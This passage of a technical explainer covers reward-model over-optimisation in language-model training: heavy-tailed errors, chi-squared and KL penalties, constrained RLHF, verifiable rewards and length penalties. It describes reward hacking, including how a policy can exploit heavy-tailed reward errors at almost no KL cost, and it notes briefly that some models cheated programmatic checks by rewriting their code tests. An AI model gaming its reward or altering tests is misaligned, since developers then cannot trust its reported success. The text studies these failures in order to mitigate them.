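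Collecting new feedback during training can also help, as new tests did for the plate's surrogate. If developers divide training into k equal rounds and fit a new reward model for each, Gao and colleagues' curve predicts an extra gain of βd log k. This assumes that α and β stay the same from round to round, which Gao and colleagues did not test.

### When the reward model's errors have heavy tails

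The reweighting formula assumes that Z is finite. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study what happens when Z is infinite. They treat the reward model's score as the sum of an answer's true value and an error. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of exceeding t shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of t, and *light-tailed* otherwise.

They prove that if scores under the reference model are heavy-tailed, some policy achieves any average score, however high, with a KL as close to zero as anyone likes. The proof constructs such a policy:

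1. Choose a very high threshold t.
2. Raise the probability of an answer that scores above t to c/t, for some fixed number c, without changing the relative probabilities of the answers above it.
3. Scale down all the other answers equally to make room.

The average score rises by at least about c, because a share c/t of the answers now score more than t. The KL divergence is roughly (c/t) × log((c/t)/P), where P is the original probability of scoring above t. As t grows, c/t shrinks faster than the logarithm grows.

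The table shows the KL for c = 10. In the heavy-tailed case the probability of scoring above t is 1/t³, and in the light-tailed case it is e⁻ᵗ. The average score rises by about 15 in the first case and 10 in the second.

| Threshold t | New share of answers above t | KL, heavy tail | KL, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

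In the last row, the heavy-tailed policy behaves like the reference model 99.999% of the time, but its average score is 15 points higher. If the extreme scores come from errors and true value is light-tailed, average true value hardly changes. Raising ρ does not help, because a high enough threshold makes the penalty negligible at any fixed weight.

If the scores have light tails, a policy with a limited KL can raise the average score only by a limited amount, which shrinks to zero as the KL does. In the light-tailed example, no policy can raise the average by 10 with a KL below 7.6.

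Light tails alone do not guarantee good answers. Kwa and colleagues prove that true value rises without limit as ρ approaches zero if error and true value are independent and both light-tailed, and if true value has no upper bound. Without independence, this result can fail even when errors average zero at every level of true value. For example, if only mediocre answers have any error, the highest scores belong almost entirely to mediocre answers that the reward model overrates.

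#### Were real reward models heavy-tailed?

Kwa and colleagues found no clear evidence of heavy tails in the two open reward models they tested, which had 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. The larger model's scores were roughly normal for 16,000 texts written by a chatbot, but ambiguous for random strings of tokens. The smaller model's scores for random strings were roughly normal.

They also searched for token strings that the larger model would score extremely highly. Using the best one in 1% of answers would have required 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raised the average score by less than 0.03. The search covered only a tiny part of the possible strings, so it could not rule out extreme scores elsewhere.

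These results suggest that heavy tails do not explain the over-optimisation that Gao and colleagues saw. Kwa and colleagues think the more likely cause is that errors and true value are not independent, so whatever earns an undeserved score also tends to make an answer worse. They could not test OpenAI's reward models, which may have had heavier tails.

A developer can remove heavy tails by capping the score. This works well for many rewards, but in a stock-trading system it would give a large loss and a ruinous one the same score.

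### Chi-squared penalties

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, propose a penalty that rises much faster for rare answers. The *chi-squared divergence* replaces the logarithm in the KL with the ratio itself:

χ² = average, over the trained model's answers, of (π(y)/π₀(y) − 1)

If the trained model gives an answer 1,000 times as often as the reference does, that answer contributes 6.9 to the average in the KL but 999 to the average in χ². In the heavy-tailed example with a threshold of 1,000, the KL was only 0.15, but χ² is about 100,000. Raising the threshold increases χ² further, so the trick becomes more expensive instead of cheaper. (This protection requires the scores to have a finite variance under the reference model.)

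Their main theorem gives a guarantee based on the correlation r between the proxy and the true reward under the reference model's behaviour. With both gains measured in standard deviations:

true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)) / r

Suppose r is 0.8 and the proxy reward rises by one standard deviation. If χ² is 1, the true reward rises by at least half a standard deviation. If χ² is 4, the lower bound is negative, so the theorem no longer guarantees an improvement. The theorem also suggests a penalty weight of √(1 − r²) times the proxy's standard deviation, although a developer has to estimate r.

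Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalties on a language model, with a larger reward model supplying the true reward.

| Training | Median true reward, five runs | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 16.37 | 0.00 |
| No penalty | 9.16 | 0.80 |
| KL penalty | 16.81 | 0.27 |
| Chi-squared penalty | 16.94 | 0.07 |

The chi-squared penalty's advantage over KL is smaller than the variation between the KL runs, though the chi-squared runs varied less. The researchers also used the true reward to choose the best weight for each penalty.

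Laidlaw and colleagues found that either penalty was far better than none. This doesn't necessarily contradict Gao and colleagues, who compared models at the same KL divergence. Laidlaw and colleagues compared models at the end of training, when the unpenalised one had drifted a long way. A penalty can prevent a collapse without being better than stopping training at the right time.

For tasks with many steps, Laidlaw and colleagues recommend penalising changes in the situations a system reaches as well as in its actions. In a simulation of insulin treatment, giving slightly less insulin than the reference policy at each step eventually took the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. Penalising differences in the resulting situations improved on the reference policy, but penalising differences in actions did not. The two approaches are equivalent for single chatbot answers but can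 diverge when a language model works through a long task.

Huang, Zhan and Xie (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, reach a similar conclusion for models that learn from a fixed set of comparisons, proving that the KL penalty is too weak to prevent overfitting. They add a chi-squared penalty by changing one line of a standard training method.

### Stopping each reward at its useful limit

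Many developers combine several reward models, each for a different quality, and each may stop tracking true quality at a different point. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, call the score at which this happens a *proxy point*. Their most successful method reverses the usual roles of reward and penalty:

minimise KL subject to each reward's average score equalling its proxy point

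Each reward has its own Lagrange multiplier. Because the constraints are equalities, a multiplier can become negative when a score rises above its proxy point, which turns that reward into a penalty.

They tested this by having GPT-2, a small language model, continue everyday conversations. One reward measured how closely a reply's wording matched a human reply, and the other measured whether the two replies had the same purpose, such as asking a question. An average of other measures of text quality and variety stood in for true quality. This average rose and then fell as either reward increased.

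The constrained method reached higher final quality than ordinary training with a KL penalty and fixed reward weights, with ten preliminary tuning runs each. Its results also held up better when training lasted three times as long. Thresholds 10% above or below the proxy points gave worse results. Finding the proxy point for each reward separately also gave worse results, because the two rewards were correlated and raising one changed the useful limit of the other.

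Maximising the rewards with the proxy points as upper limits gave lower quality than holding the scores at those points. Moskovitz and colleagues attribute this to unstable training.

All the versions need at least occasional measurements of true quality to find the thresholds. A developer could also use these measurements to stop an ordinary run early, but a single stopping time cannot suit several rewards with different limits. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) adapts the method to a single learned reward model, using the most cautious threshold from several unpenalised runs.

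### Rewards that a program can check

Since 2025, much training of reasoning models has used a program to check answers and assign rewards, such as 1 for the correct answer to a mathematics problem and 0 for anything else. This approach uses no learned reward model, and because such a reward is bounded, it cannot have heavy tails. A model can still cheat if it can tamper with the check, as some did by rewriting the tests for their code.

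For these rewards, the reweighting formula multiplies the odds of a correct answer by exp(1/ρ). The table shows the effect on problems of different difficulty.

| Reference model's success rate | With ρ = 1 | With ρ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 73% | almost 100% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.3% | 96% |
| 1 in a million | 0.0003% | 2.2% |

If the check is reliable, the penalty limits success on the hardest problems without preventing any errors in the reward. A penalty on distance caused the same loss when the surrogate was accurate.

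*DAPO* (2025) describes an openly released training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University that drops the KL penalty. The paper argues that a model learning to reason at length has to move far from its starting point, so the restriction is unnecessary. The system scored 50% on a 2024 mathematics competition, compared with 47% for an earlier system that used the same base model and twice as many training steps. The paper reports the gain from each of its other changes but not from this one, so the result does not show how much removing the penalty helped.

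Like DAPO, *UloRL* (2025), which trains models to write very long answers, removes the penalty, and *Listwise Policy Optimization* (2026) sets its weight to zero. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) describes two further arguments for dropping it: the model can explore more, and training needs less memory. However, *When Does Momentum Help in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards?* (2026), a theoretical study, keeps a KL penalty to a fixed reference model.

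### Length penalties

A check on the final answer doesn't measure how long the model takes to reach it. Longer reasoning can improve accuracy, but it takes more time and computing power, so many developers add a length penalty.

DAPO starts penalising long answers before they reach the length limit. There is no penalty for the first 16,384 tokens. The penalty then rises linearly to 1 at 20,480 tokens, where the program cuts the answer off. Before the penalty, a correct answer scores 1 and an incorrect one −1, so a correct answer of 18,432 tokens scores 0.5 in total.

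Beyond the 16,384-token allowance, another 1,000 tokens lower the reward by about 0.24. Turning a wrong answer into a right one adds 2, so those tokens are worth using only if they raise the chance of a correct answer by more than 12 percentage points. Within the allowance, tokens carry no penalty, so any improvement justifies using them. On hard problems, where extra reasoning helps a little, the best length under this reward is therefore exactly 16,384 tokens, for the same reason that a linear penalty kept the plate at 4 mm.

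Adding this penalty raised the competition score from 38% to 41%. An earlier change, ignoring answers that hit the cut-off instead of marking them wrong, had raised it from 30% to 36%. DAPO argues that this helped because punishing sound reasoning just for being too long confuses the model. *Towards Flash Thinking via Decoupled Advantage Policy Optimization* (2025) takes the opposite approach and treats exceeding the maximum length as worse than a wrong answer.

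#### Penalties with no length limit

Other designs penalise every increase in length, as a weighted-sum penalty does. One gives a correct answer a reward of 1 − γ × length, where γ is a small penalty weight. According to *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026), simply adding such a penalty to a reward for correctness often makes models perform worse. One reason is that the penalty for a given length is the same for easy and hard problems.

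*On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) describes another design, which compares the length of each correct answer with the lengths of the model's other correct answers to the same problem. At full strength, a correct answer of average length gets a reward of 0.5, one a standard deviation shorter gets 0.73, and one a standard deviation longer gets 0.27. This allows more tokens for hard problems, but it never stops rewarding shorter answers, because the average falls as the answers get shorter.

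*Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard* (2025) reports that accuracy collapses once that pressure makes answers shorter than the model needs. Some developers therefore make the length penalty depend on the problem's difficulty. One method in the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) estimates difficulty from how often the model solves a problem, and penalises length less on problems the model often gets wrong.

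#### Do answers gather just under the limit?

The plate's behaviour suggests that answers should cluster at a length limit when more reasoning keeps helping, and stop well short of it when a problem is easy. The published evidence on this is mostly indirect and varies with the kind of penalty.

Some penalties are designed to push answers to the limit. *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) describes a model whose prompts set a budget between 1,024 and 16,384 tokens. For about 300 training steps, the reward favoured using exactly the budgeted number of tokens. For about 100 more steps, it only discouraged exceeding the budget, so that the model would use fewer tokens where it could.

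Rewarding a model for approaching a set length can also lead it to pad its output with repetition, according to *RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* (2026), which describes a model that predicts search queries. The report recommends limiting only excess length, and rewarding a shorter answer only if its quality holds up. When the model was trained with a constant penalty on length, it eventually stopped producing any reasoning, and its predictions lost their connection to the user's input.

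A reward for unused tokens encourages the model to stop before the limit. *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes one such method and another that cuts off and penalises any answer that exceeds a strict limit. With the strict limit alone, finishing early earns no extra reward, so training favours any extra reasoning that helps, up to the limit.
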